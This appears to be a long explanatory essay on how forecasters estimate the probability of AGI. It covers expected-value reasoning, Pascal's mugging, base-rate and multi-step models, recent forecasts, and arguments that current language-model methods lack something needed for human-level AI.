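On this scale, "unlikely" can mean 40%, which will surprise many readers. The scale stops at 1%, so it has no term for the 0.4% that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave transformative AGI by 2043. Lifland and colleagues gave a range of 35% to 65% for top-expert-dominating AI before 2028, which runs from "unlikely" to "likely".

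The directive also forbids analysts to state a likelihood and a level of confidence in the same sentence. Likelihood is how probable the event is, while confidence depends on the quality of the evidence and reasoning behind the estimate. An analyst can be highly confident that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, but have very little confidence in an estimate that AGI has a 5% chance of arriving by some date. Low confidence in the 5% means that the analyst would readily change the figure if better evidence turned up, not that the event is less likely.

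### Fermi's ten per cent

A well-known dispute over such a phrase took place early in 1939. The physicist Leo Szilard had just learned that German chemists had split the uranium atom. He saw that if each splitting atom released enough neutrons, they could split more atoms in a chain reaction, which might lead to bombs. He asked Isidor Rabi, a physicist at Columbia University, to urge secrecy on Enrico Fermi, who had independently thought of the chain reaction.

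Szilard (1968) recalled in *Reminiscences* that Fermi's response was "Nuts!". When Rabi and Szilard asked him why, Fermi said there was a "remote possibility" that splitting uranium would release neutrons and that somebody could then make a chain reaction. Rabi asked what he meant by remote, and Fermi said ten per cent. Rabi replied that ten per cent was not remote "if it means that we may die of it", and that he would get excited if a doctor gave him a ten per cent chance of dying of pneumonia.

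Rabi objected that Fermi had moved from "unlikely" to "negligible" without considering what was at stake, though he didn't dispute Fermi's number. As Szilard saw it, Fermi thought the conservative thing was to play down the possibility, while Szilard himself thought it was to assume the worst and take precautions. Finding out more also took little money or time. Szilard borrowed $2,000 and rented a gram of radium, and on 3 March he and a colleague, Walter Zinn, detected the neutrons in a single afternoon.

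People now retell the story in arguments about AI. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book warning against superintelligence, asks what physical argument Fermi had for a figure as low as 10%. The question is reasonable, but in January 1939 nobody had measured whether splitting uranium released neutrons. The outcome also can't show that Fermi's number was wrong. If a scientist correctly gives each of a hundred bold ideas a 10% chance, about ten should succeed, and each success could later be told as a story about an expert who failed to see what was coming.

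### Rutherford and moonshine

In September 1933, Szilard read a newspaper report of a speech in which Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the time, dismissed talk of industrial power from atoms as "moonshine". Szilard first thought of a chain reaction while pondering this on a walk through London. Nine years later, Fermi's team in Chicago ran the first nuclear reactor.

Rutherford's claim was narrower than the legend. Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986), in *Nuclear Fission*, quote him as saying that it was moonshine to expect useful atomic energy "with the means at present at our disposal" and with present knowledge. This was true, because physicists were then firing protons at atoms. Only about one proton in a hundred million caused a reaction, so the process used far more energy than it released. In the terms used for AGI, Rutherford was right that nobody could build a power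 source in 1933, but that was little evidence about whether somebody would build one by 1943. By 1936 he was saying that slow neutrons opened new possibilities.

Szilard wasn't consistently right either. He first proposed beryllium and later tried indium, neither of which can sustain a chain reaction. On 21 December 1938 he wrote to the British Admiralty to withdraw his patent because he couldn't make the process work. That same month in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann were finding the evidence that uranium splits. Rabi, who gave Fermi a good answer in 1939, had publicly agreed with Rutherford in 1933.

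These two stories show little about how often experts wrongly dismiss a technology, because people remember them for how spectacularly the dismissals failed. To find a base rate, somebody would need to list predictions and dismissals before anyone knew the outcome, and then count how many were right. The history of atomic energy alone would supply many forgotten hopes that came to nothing. Badash and colleagues report that in 1900 a chemist wondered whether discs of radium would soon light bicycle lamps, and that a few years later newspapers described cars that could circle the Earth on an ounce of it. In 1933 a physicist in Berlin had hopes for experiments that used lightning on a Swiss mountain to bombard atoms.

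The stories show that a leading expert can be right about every known method and still be proved wrong within a few years by an unknown one. We can't infer from them whether this happens once in five times or once in five hundred.

### When a chance is negligible

A simple rule covers most decisions about unlikely events. It is worth acting if

probability × loss averted > cost of acting

The lowest probability that justifies action is the cost of acting divided by the loss averted. Any probability below this threshold is negligible for that decision, though it may not be negligible for another.

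Suppose, with invented figures, that a government can spend $100 million on a plan that would avert $5 billion in losses if AGI arrives by some deadline. The plan's expected savings exceed its cost if the probability of AGI by that deadline is above 100 million ÷ 5 billion, or 2%. If the plan would avert $100 billion in losses, that threshold falls to 0.1%.

| Chance of AGI by the deadline | Expected saving if the plan averts $5 billion | Expected saving if it averts $100 billion |
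|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | $20 million: not worth the cost | $400 million: worth it |
| 5% | $250 million: worth it | $5 billion: worth it |
| 20% | $1 billion: worth it | $20 billion: worth it |

With $5 billion at stake, the government can reasonably ignore a 0.4% chance but not a 5% chance. It should act on either if $100 billion is at stake. Even when a probability is high enough to act on, its size limits how much the government should spend. For example, a 5% chance with $5 billion at stake would not justify a plan costing $300 million.

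Price (2023) also argues, in general terms, in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that the worse a possible disaster, the less probable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. His example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. NASA's managers said they aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of one in 100,000, while its engineers put the risk at about one in 100 launches. For a technology that might kill everyone, Price suggests that the risk should be no higher than the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, which he puts at roughly one in ten million flights.

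Three things complicate the use of this rule for AI. First, the relevant probability is that of the loss, not just of the technology arriving. Someone who gives AGI a 5% chance by some date, and thinks one such arrival in ten would be disastrous, gives disaster a 0.5% chance. Second, acting on a false alarm also does harm. A long halt to AI research, for example, might delay useful medicines. Price quotes the philosopher Heather Douglas, who observes that emergency rooms accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, whereas criminal courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. Third, the benefit of acting depends on how much of the loss the plan would prevent.

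### Pascal's mugging

The main objection to the rule is that it seems to let anyone demand anything by describing a large enough loss or reward. *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) gives the standard version, a dialogue between Blaise Pascal and an unarmed mugger. The mugger claims to have magical powers and offers to reward Pascal tomorrow if he hands over his wallet today. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger will deliver at one in 10 quadrillion. The money in the wallet is worth one happy day to him, so the mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life. The expected gain is 1,000 ÷ 10 = 100 days, in exchange for one. Pascal finds no error in the arithmetic and hands over his wallet.

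The advice earlier in this section makes Pascal's position worse. Cromwell's rule forbids him to put the chance at zero. When he calls the story very improbable, the mugger reminds him that "we are all fallible", and the formula for flawed arguments requires him to take that into account. However low a probability Pascal names, the mugger can promise a larger reward.

Philosophers disagree about what has gone wrong. One proposal is to ignore probabilities below some tiny threshold, but any threshold looks arbitrary. Another is to deny that value can grow without limit, so that the mugger can't keep raising the offer. In *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, Russell (2022) continues the dialogue, and a friend advises Pascal to allow for mistakes in his own calculation of expected value. A further reply is that Pascal has no better reason to think that paying the mugger will bring a vast reward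 than that refusing will. Ord and colleagues reason similarly about the worry that dropping a pencil might somehow destroy the world. They answer that not dropping it seems just as likely to do so, so the two chances cancel out.

A chance of several per cent avoids the objection whichever of these replies is right. A 5% chance justified the government's plan with ordinary sums of money, so the stakes needn't be astronomical. Evidence can also change or test estimates of this size. The chance that 2024 YR4 would hit the Moon stood at 4.3% until new measurements removed it, and forecasters who say 5% on many questions can check whether about one in twenty comes true. The symmetry reply doesn't apply either, because a 5% chance of AGI rests on particular facts about AI systems, and no equally probable event of the opposite kind cancels it out. People who prepare for dangers of this size will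 also see some of them arrive during their lives, whereas somebody who pays one mugger a day at odds of one in 10 quadrillion will almost certainly never be repaid.

Some people compare concern about AI with Pascal's mugging. Price similarly replies that the probabilities of disaster experts give are far from tiny. *If Anyone Builds It* accepts that even a chance of everyone dying would not be worth thinking about if it were sufficiently remote.

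There is no sharp line between the two cases. A 0.4% chance is still large enough to act on, since people insure their houses against fires that are about as unlikely in any one year. But suppose someone puts the chance of AGI by next month at one in a billion, only because they might be wrong about something. Nobody could check that number or distinguish it from one in a trillion, and any decision based on it would depend almost entirely on how large a loss they chose to imagine.

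The objection can also arise when individuals ask what difference they make. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* replaces magic with realistic but minute chances that an everyday act will affect humanity's long-term future. A person might give AGI a 20% chance and still have only a one in a billion chance of changing the outcome with a small donation. One reply is to assess the whole effort first. If a billion such donations would together be worth making, each is a small share of a sensible project, much as one vote is a small share of an election. This reply fails if the whole effort has only a minute chance of success.

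## The case for a low probability

People who think AGI is possible but unlikely soon have published probabilities from 0.4% to about 20%, for different kinds of machine and different deadlines. Some reason from how long comparable projects have taken, some from the number of separate things that would have to go right, and some from the pace of current trends.

### At least ten per cent by 2036

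Holden Karnofsky gave an early version of this view when he led the Open Philanthropy Project, an American grant-making organisation that was about to make the dangers of AI a priority. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) put the chance of "transformative AI" within twenty years (by May 2036) at "at least 10% with moderate robustness, and at least 1% with high robustness". These were lower bounds, and he was fairly confident that a thorough investigation would arrive at 10% or more, and highly confident that it would arrive at 1% or more.

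By transformative AI he meant AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. This is an easier target than the transformative AGI of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, because a system could qualify by greatly speeding up a few sciences, even if it lacked many ordinary human abilities.

Karnofsky put little weight on surveys of researchers, because he thought most respondents answered without much thought. He relied more on long conversations with three young researchers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, who were listing the kinds of human reasoning that machines couldn't do. The list didn't look especially long, and many items on it seemed likely to share a solution. He concluded that one to three further breakthroughs as general as deep learning (the training of large neural networks on data) might be enough. He admitted that the three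 were his friends and not a representative sample, and that readers couldn't check undocumented conversations.

He also explained why this was not a Pascal's mugging. Being unable to prove that a probability is tiny is no reason to think it large, and he had rejected such arguments before. But here his investigation could have led him to a lower estimate. If the researchers had produced a longer and more varied list of problems, he would have gone well below 10%. He gave another ambitious technology, meat grown from stem cells, a chance of 5% or less of competing with ordinary meat within the same twenty years. Half of those years have now passed, and AI has advanced enough that there is little reason to lower his floor.

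In November 2016 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, defended a similar number for a different claim. He thought there was "a reasonable chance (>10%)" that somebody would build "prosaic" AGI, meaning AGI built without any fundamentally new idea about how intelligence works. He saw no convincing argument against it, and the previous thirty years had shown that learning algorithms with plenty of data and computing power could do surprisingly well compared with methods that require an understanding of thought.

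Christiano's 10% is his probability that known kinds of methods are enough to build AGI, with no deadline. He added that if prosaic AGI is possible, there is a significant chance of broadly human-level AGI within ten to twenty years, but he put no number on that chance. Quoting his figure as a 10% chance of AGI by 2036 would therefore be a mistake.

### Base rates

Another way to estimate the probability is to look at how long ambitious research projects usually take, as Davidson (2021) did for Open Philanthropy in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*. He defined AGI as one or more programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money. He asked what probability of AGI someone should assign if they had gone into isolation in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth conference that founded the field, and had since heard only how much effort was going into AI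 and that nobody had built AGI yet.

The case starts from a rule that Pierre-Simon Laplace devised to estimate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. Applied to AGI, the rule treats each year as a trial with a fixed but unknown chance of success. Before the first trial, the forecaster assumes one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. The chance of success in the next year is then the share of successes among all trials, real and imaginary, which is 1/(n + 2) after n failed years.

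Laplace's rule is far too optimistic at the start. It would have given the researchers of 1956 a 50% chance of building AGI in their first year and a 91% chance within ten years. Counting trials in months instead of years would raise the ten-year figure to 99%, even though the facts would be the same.

Davidson keeps the one imaginary success but adds many more imaginary failures. Call their number b. The chance of success in the first year is then 1/(b + 1). After n real failures, the chance that the next year also fails is (b + n)/(b + n + 1). To find the chance that the next m years all fail, multiply m fractions of this sort:

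(b + n)/(b + n + 1) × (b + n + 1)/(b + n + 2) × … × (b + n + m − 1)/(b + n + m)

Each denominator cancels the numerator that follows it, which leaves (b + n)/(b + n + m). So the chance of at least one success in the next m years is

m/(b + n + m)

Davidson's central value for the first-year chance is 1/300, which makes b equal to 299. The 70 years since 1956 count as failures. The chance of AGI in the ten years after 2026 is therefore 10/(299 + 70 + 10), or about 2.6%. Laplace's rule, with b equal to 1, gives 10/81, or about 12%.

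The 70 years of failure hardly affect the lower figure. They reduce the chance of AGI in the following year only from 1 in 300 to 1 in 370, because someone who expected AGI to take centuries isn't surprised when it fails to arrive in decades. Davidson concludes more generally that the failure so far is weak evidence against AGI by 2036. Anyone who gets much less than 5% with this method must have thought, before the research began, that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years.

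The estimate therefore depends almost entirely on the first-year chance of 1/300. Davidson chose that figure by looking at several groups of past achievements, including famous mathematical conjectures and technologies that changed the nature of work. One group contained eleven advances that serious scientific fields had set out to make, which took a median of 75 years. He calls all these comparisons fairly weak and would accept any first-year chance between 1/1000 and 1/100. That range gives a chance of about 0.9% to 5.6% over the ten years after 2026.

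Calendar years are also a poor measure of effort, since AI research uses far more people and computers now than in 1956. So Davidson also defined trials in other ways. In one version, each 1% increase in the total research done counts as a trial. In another, each 1% increase in the computing power used for the largest AI system does. Both quantities have grown fast, so recent years contain many more trials. Davidson estimated the chance of AGI by 2036 at 4% using calendar years, 8% using research effort and 15% using computing power.

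He gave these three versions equal weight and allowed a 10% chance that AGI is impossible. This produced a central estimate of an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, and other assumptions he found plausible gave estimates from 1% to 18%. *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), an explanation of the model by Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends, gives the model's later probabilities as about 11% by 2050 and 20% by 2100.

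An obvious objection to the model is that it leaves out visible progress, so a year in which AI learns to write software counts the same as a year in which nothing happens. Davidson lists this as a weakness and accepts that, for some people, evidence about how close AGI is will matter most. In 2021 he thought the omission made his near-term figures too high, since the best systems were nowhere near AGI. In 2026 it probably makes them too low, because the person in isolation doesn't know that AI agents now rewrite large programs and prove famous theorems.

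Bayes' rule shows how much this could matter. Suppose, using an invented figure, that systems as good as those of 2026 are ten times as probable if AGI is less than ten years away as they are if it isn't. The 2.6% then rises to about 21%. With a factor of two, it rises to about 5%. The base rate is a reasonable starting point, but it isn't enough for anyone who has looked at the systems themselves.

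Another criticism is that the yearly chance of success surely changes over time. Davidson compared his model with others in which researchers must complete several steps, so that success is nearly impossible in the early years. After a few decades the two kinds of model agreed to within a factor of two, but this was because the models with steps assumed nothing about how many steps remained, which someone with more information would want to estimate.

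### Ten steps to transformative AGI

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders list ten things that must all happen for transformative AGI to exist by 2043. They estimate the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones have happened, and multiply the ten probabilities together.

They put the chance of finding suitable algorithms at 60%. Progress had been fast, but long and expensive efforts had still not produced driverless cars that matched human drivers on cost and quality. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said it was obvious that AI would outperform radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten, but seven years later hospitals were short of radiologists. Researchers could not even simulate a worm with 302 nerve cells well enough to make it crawl.

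The next step, given a 40% probability, was for AI to learn jobs faster than people do. Human experts spend twenty or thirty years learning, largely by trial and error. An AI chef that learned this way could not bake a hundred soufflés one after another any faster than a human chef. Even an AI with a human's ability to learn might therefore miss the 2043 deadline. To speed up learning, developers would need realistic simulations, enormous records of people at work, or many copies of a system learning in parallel.

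Allyn-Feuer and Sanders considered cost the hardest step and gave it a 16% probability. They estimated that the brain performs between 10^20 and 10^21 operations a second. On 2023 chips, that much computing would have cost between $250,000 and $2.5 million an hour, while their target was $25 an hour. They expected better chips to cut the cost by a factor of about a hundred at most. The rest of the reduction would have to come from software that needs far less computing than the brain does.

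They gave 60% to cheap and capable robots. A $200,000 robot that works for 20,000 hours would cost only $10 an hour. But for AI to do a tenth of the world's work, factories might have to make 40 million robots a year. They put the chance of producing enough chips and electricity at 46%. If AGI needed about 100,000 silicon wafers (the discs from which manufacturers cut chips), making them would be easy, but making a billion would be close to impossible. A new chip factory takes three to five years to build.

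The other five steps involve avoiding decisions or disasters that could delay transformative AGI past the deadline. Governments might regulate AI heavily once people fear for their jobs, and early AGIs might advise slowing down. The paper estimates a 40% chance of a severe war and a 75% chance that such a war would cause this delay, which leaves a 70% chance that war does not. The main concern is Taiwan, which made 92% of the world's most advanced chips in 2019. The last two steps are avoiding delays from pandemics and economic depressions.

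The table gives their ten estimates and two recalculations. The figures in the recalculations are invented, to show how far the answer moves.

| Step | Estimate in 2023 | First three steps raised | Robots unnecessary, later steps raised too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable algorithms | 60% | 95% | 95% |
| Learning faster than people | 40% | 80% | 80% |
| Running cost under $25 an hour | 16% | 50% | 50% |
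| Cheap, capable robots | 60% | 60% | 100% |
| Enough chips and power | 46% | 46% | 70% |
| No delay from regulation | 70% | 70% | 80% |
| No delay caused by AI itself | 90% | 90% | 95% |
| No delay from war | 70% | 70% | 85% |
| No delay from pandemics | 90% | 90% | 97% |
| No delay from a depression | 95% | 95% | 98% |
| **All ten** | **0.4%** | **4%** | **16%** |

Evidence from 2026 bears most directly on the first three steps. The agents of late 2026 can already do long research and programming tasks, which is a good sign for the algorithms, although critics still think something is missing. The agents also acquired these skills without decades of practice, though this is weaker evidence about learning physical trades. And they run on commercial chips at prices that companies routinely pay. If AGI descends from these systems, the brain may be a poor guide to how much computing it needs.

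Raising the probabilities of those three steps multiplies the final probability by ten, to 4%. Even complete certainty about all three would bring it only to about 10%, because the robots, the chip factories and the five possible delays would still lower it. A reader who disagrees with the paper only about software therefore still gets a low probability.

The last column makes changes that the paper allows for. The paper says that readers who think robots are unnecessary should set that step to 100%, and that those who expect AGI within five or ten years should lower the chances of a delay, since there would be less time for a war or depression to happen first. With these changes and more optimism about chips, the result is 16%. But removing the robot step also changes the outcome being estimated to something closer to AGI in the loose sense.

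### Whether the multiplication is fair

Some people distrust estimates made by multiplying ten probabilities, because the product is almost always small. Ten steps at 90% each give 35%, while ten steps at 99% give 90%, and few people can tell by intuition whether a step deserves 90% or 99%. The objection, usually called the multiple-stage fallacy, is that someone can make nearly any event look improbable by dividing it into enough stages.

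In 2015, for example, the forecaster Nate Silver described six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination, and gave him a 50% chance at each, or about 2% overall. Trump won the nomination. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders explain that the estimate went wrong because a candidate who has survived five stages is probably stronger than anyone thought, and so has a better than 50% chance at the sixth. If the first stage had a 50% chance and each later stage an 80% chance given success so far, the product would have been about 16%.

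The same mistake could easily occur with AI. If researchers have found algorithms for AGI, they are probably also better at making AI learn quickly and cheaply than anyone expected in 2023. Estimates for those steps should assume that the algorithms have been found, and may therefore be much higher than the estimates a person would give today.

A separate mistake is to leave out other routes to the same result. The authors compare technology to a foggy forest where boulders block many paths. Showing that one path is blocked proves little, because a traveller needs only one open path. If transformative AGI could arrive without one of the ten steps, the product of the steps' probabilities is too low.

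They answer both charges. They say they described the steps in general terms, without assuming any particular algorithm, and that their only firm technical assumption is that AGI will run on transistor chips from large factories. They also say they adjusted the estimates to fit a world on its way to AGI. In such a world, they expect people to build chip factories and power stations much faster than now, but they also expect more regulation and a greater risk of war, because other countries may feel threatened. Assuming that the earlier steps succeed can therefore lower some estimates as well as raise others.

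Writing the steps down also corrects for people's tendency to overestimate the chance that many things will all go right. It shows where two people disagree, because someone who thinks 0.4% is absurd has to identify which numbers are wrong, as in the table above.

An AGI too expensive at first for ordinary work might still be worth running to design cheaper software, chips and robots, which would make several later steps much easier at once. This possibility is hard to fit into the list of ten steps. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders doubted it would help in time. They expected expensive AGI to appear late in the period, when factories would still take years to build, and they thought the first AGIs would not quickly solve logistical problems that thousands of clever people had worked on for decades. The AI Futures Project, by contrast, expects AI to automate AI research first and speed up everything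 after it. The dispute over the ten steps is therefore largely about whether that acceleration will happen, which can't be settled by arithmetic.

### Low odds in 2025 and 2026

The more recent low estimates come from people who follow AI closely and expect it to change the world. In March 2025, Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. That autumn, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt gave this forecast about a 6% chance of being right in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*

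Anthropic had described a system that surpasses Nobel Prize winners in most fields, works alone for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed. Greenblatt turned this description into testable conditions. The system should be able to carry on AI research with little or no human help, do nearly all the remote research work of any one company in most scientific fields, and do the vast majority of office jobs that people can do remotely. He would count the forecast as clearly wrong if AI obviously couldn't do any of these things by the start of July 2027.

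Greenblatt doubted the forecast of powerful AI in March 2027 mainly because it required progress far above the trend. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, tracks the length of software tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Greenblatt extended METR's trend to the end of 2026 and got tasks of about 16 hours at a 50% success rate, or three hours at 80%. These were tidy test tasks with results that were easy to check, and he expected AI to do worse on ordinary work inside an AI company. But when he worked backwards from the March 2027 date, he found that AI would have to automate all research engineering by about December 2026.

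He considered how AI might progress faster than the trend. AI could speed up its own development, but he thought large gains would come only once it was considerably more capable. A breakthrough could also be enough, but he estimated that breakthroughs that large happen roughly once every ten years. He had more sympathy for people who noticed that AI had gone from almost useless to fairly good at independent programming in eighteen months, and who expected it to get the rest of the way in another eighteen.

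Greenblatt's low figure was for a particular date about sixteen months away. He thought AI at least as capable as what Anthropic calls "powerful AI" was plausible within five years and more likely than not within ten. He called even a 6% probability very concerning, and he has since revised his forecasts.

In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) defends what he calls "responsible AI scepticism", without giving a numerical probability. Responsible sceptics accept that AI is improving fast and that machines could in principle do whatever human minds do, but they doubt that AI will soon automate its own development, quickly become superintelligent and then transform the world within a few years.

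One of his reasons is that the forecast needs unusually strong evidence, because it describes the largest and fastest change in human history and such changes are rare. Karnofsky considered this point in 2016 and agreed that the burden of proof was fairly high, but he noted that the agricultural and industrial revolutions both happened in the past 10,000 years, the industrial one in the past 300. One such event in 300 years would suggest a chance of about 3% per decade, close to what Davidson's formula gives. That prior is low, but a great deal of evidence should be enough to raise it.

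Williams grants that the evidence is considerable. He cites METR's finding that the length of tasks AI can complete has doubled every three to four months since 2024, compared with about every seven months since 2019. He also cites its assessment that Anthropic's models have improved nearly twice as fast since October 2025 as before, probably in large part because AI itself contributed. This faster progress weakens Greenblatt's argument from trends, though doubling the pace still falls well short of the leap he thought necessary for powerful AI by early 2027.

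Williams also insists that sceptics have no conclusive argument. He thinks their best reasons show at most that the change will be slower, more uneven and less extreme than enthusiasts expect, not that enthusiasts are wrong about its direction. He concludes that sceptics must accept that they may be mistaken, and that this possibility should weigh heavily in collective decisions.

In a conversation published on 27 November 2026, Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project discussed whether AI will improve itself so fast that it surpasses every human expert before 2029. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, puts Erdil's probability at around 20% and Kokotajlo's at more than 50%. Erdil himself put it slightly differently, giving a 10–20% chance of what he called a software-only singularity over the next three years.

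AI could improve enormously without more chips or more data from the outside world. Better AI would find ways to use the same chips more efficiently, which would produce still better AI, over many rounds. Ten years of progress might then take six months. Erdil thinks the present evidence is too weak to make this probable, and he called it his main disagreement with both Kokotajlo and Christiano, who now argues that extreme superintelligence could come soon. If the loop stops early, progress will depend more on building chip factories and collecting data, which take time. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

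The gap between 20% and 50% is smaller than it sounds. A 20% probability is odds of 1 to 4, so evidence four times as probable if Kokotajlo is right as if he is wrong would move Erdil to even odds. Patel reports that both men thought the difference was not huge, and that society needed a serious plan at either probability. They disagreed more about what to do, since Erdil thought it was too early to pause AI development.

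### Near deadlines and later ones

Most people who give low figures for a near deadline expect much more from a later one:

| Who | When stated | Target | Nearer deadline | Later deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky | May 2016 | Transformative AI | At least 10% by 2036 | No figure |
| Davidson | March 2021 | AGI at human cost or less | 8% by 2036 | 20% by 2100 |
| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders | 2023 | Transformative AGI | 0.4% by 2043 | "Rather likely" by 2100 |
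| Greenblatt, for Redwood Research | Autumn 2025 | Powerful AI | About 6% by early 2027 | Over 50% within ten years |
| Erdil, as told by Patel | November 2026 | AI beyond every human expert; for the later date, full automation | About 20% before 2029 | 50% by 2040 |

Davidson is the exception because of his method. In his basic formula, each year of failure makes success in the next slightly less likely, because it is evidence that the problem is harder than people hoped. If the first-year chance is 1/300 and 70 years have passed without success, the cumulative chance of AGI reaches 50% only after another 369 years.

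Greenblatt's figures imply that the chance of AGI arriving in a given period rises over time. A constant 6% chance every sixteen months would add up to a little under 40% after ten years, but he said more than 50%. He expects the chance to rise because he thinks the machines are getting closer to AGI. Agreeing with his estimate for early 2027 therefore gives no reason to expect that AGI will still be missing in 2035.

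## The case that present methods lack something necessary

Greenblatt expects the chance of AGI to rise each year because he thinks machines are getting closer to it. Some prominent researchers think the machines may be approaching only the limit of what language models can do. These critics accept that human-level AI is possible but think it needs at least one idea that nobody has yet found or made to work. If they are right, test scores could keep improving for years and then level off short of AGI.

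### Predicting the physical world

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks the missing piece is a world model, a system that predicts how a situation will change, including after a given action. A machine could use it to compare several actions before taking one. LeCun led AI research at Meta for twelve years, then left to build such models at a new company, AMI, for which he raised a reported $1 billion (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*).

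In Seoul in October 2026, LeCun accepted that language models do very well at programming and mathematics. According to IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), a Chinese news report, he explained that these tasks involve predictable sequences, whereas most information about the real world is much harder to predict. A language model can assign a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word, but nobody can list every possible next second of a video, in which each leaf on a tree may move in countless ways. LeCun proposes a network that ignores unpredictable details and forecasts only a summary, such as that the car ahead will turn left.

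LeCun argues that more text won't fill the gap, because people rarely write down what they know about how objects behave. He often compares the data a child takes in through the eyes with the text used to train a large language model. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and if the eyes send the brain about two megabytes a second, the child has taken in roughly 10^14 bytes, about as much as all the model's training text. But the comparison is weaker than it looks, because most of what the eyes send is repetition, and people blind from birth grow up with normal intelligence on far less data. Blind children still touch and move things, so LeCun could be right that acting in the world matters even if the number of bytes doesn't.

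Another of his arguments has held up poorly. In 2023 he said that language models must fail on long tasks because their mistakes accumulate. If each word has a chance e of taking the answer irrecoverably off course, an answer of n words stays on course with probability (1 − e)^n. With e at 0.1% and n at 10,000, that is about 0.005%. The agents of 2026 routinely produce much longer work. They run their code, notice errors and go back to fix them, so most mistakes are recoverable.

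### New skills and general rules

François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests, distinguishes skill from intelligence. A system can become skilled at almost anything with enough practice, but he measures intelligence by how little experience the system needs to learn something new. In his account, a basic language model stores a vast number of patterns and applies whichever fit best. A larger model stores more patterns, but solving an unfamiliar problem requires assembling a new procedure and checking whether it works.

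In a 2025 talk, Chollet supported this with scores on the first ARC-AGI test, which consists of small visual puzzles. Since 2019, developers had increased the computing power used to train basic language models about 50,000-fold, but the models' scores had risen only from zero to about 10%. The technical report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) gives scores of 97% and 98% for two people who tried the test's private puzzles. Yet OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering, had already scored 75.7% in December 2024. Chollet was therefore right that scale alone was not enough, but developers soon found the missing ingredient and added it to a language model.

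The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thinks neural networks lack reliable abstraction, meaning the ability to learn a general rule and apply it to any case. In the 1990s he trained a small network to copy binary numbers, using only even numbers, which end in 0. When he gave it an odd number such as 1111, it tended to answer 1110. A person would see that the output always equals the input. The network had learned to handle each digit separately, and none of its training examples had a 1 in the last place.

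Marcus argues that however many examples a system learns from, the real world will always contain unfamiliar cases. He wants to combine neural networks with symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules and variables that can stand for anything. This view was unpopular for a long time. Noema's *Deep Learning Alone Isn’t Getting Us To Human-Like AI* recounts that in the early 2010s, LeCun and other leaders of the field hoped neural networks might replace symbols altogether.

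In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was found to write compact symbolic descriptions of unfamiliar games for its own use. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called this "extraordinarily vindicating", but said the key question was how robust the ability is. He expected many problems with open-ended tasks, and noted that outsiders know little about how the system works. Astra's behaviour supports his view that symbols are useful. But if a neural network learned to use them through training, that behaviour also weakens the case that present methods can't supply them.

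### Learning after training

A more basic objection comes from Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, the study of how machines learn by trial and error. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025 that a language model learns to predict what a person would say, whereas an animal learns what happens when it acts. An animal also has goals, so it can tell whether an action worked, and it keeps learning all its life. A language model mostly stops learning when its training ends, because its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, stay fixed while people use it.

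More text would add to the model's record of what people have said, but wouldn't let it learn from the results of its own actions. Developers also can't prepare a model in advance for everything it will meet, such as the habits of a particular office. Sutton also wrote "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay often quoted in favour of scaling. In it he argues that general methods using more computing power eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge. He thinks language models may be beaten in the same way, because they depend so heavily on human writing.

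Developers already use reinforcement learning. They have models attempt programming and mathematics problems, check the answers automatically, and strengthen whatever led to success. This weakens the claim that language models only imitate people. But this training happens before release, on tasks developers have chosen, so it doesn't answer the objection about learning after release.

Continuing to train a network causes problems of its own. In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen found that a network that had learned to add one to numbers lost this skill while learning to add two. Networks can also become worse at learning. In a study published in 2024, Sutton and his colleagues gave networks a series of 2,000 picture-sorting tasks, and accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the last. Continually resetting a few little-used parts of the network prevented the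 decline. This was a change of method, but they had shown it working only in networks far smaller than today's language models.

### The AAAI survey

Many others shared these critics' doubts in 2025. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, surveyed 475 people for a report on the future of the field. Of those who answered, 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

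News outlets paraphrased this differently. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* reported it as a judgement on large language models, TechSpot as a judgement on adding computing power and data, and Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* as a judgement on neural networks alone. AAAI's phrase is broader than the first of these and vaguer than all three. It is unclear whether "scaling up" includes longer reasoning, more reinforcement learning, or tools such as a computer on which the model can run programs. The agents of late 2026 depend on all of these, so respondents might disagree about whether they are a current approach scaled up or something new.

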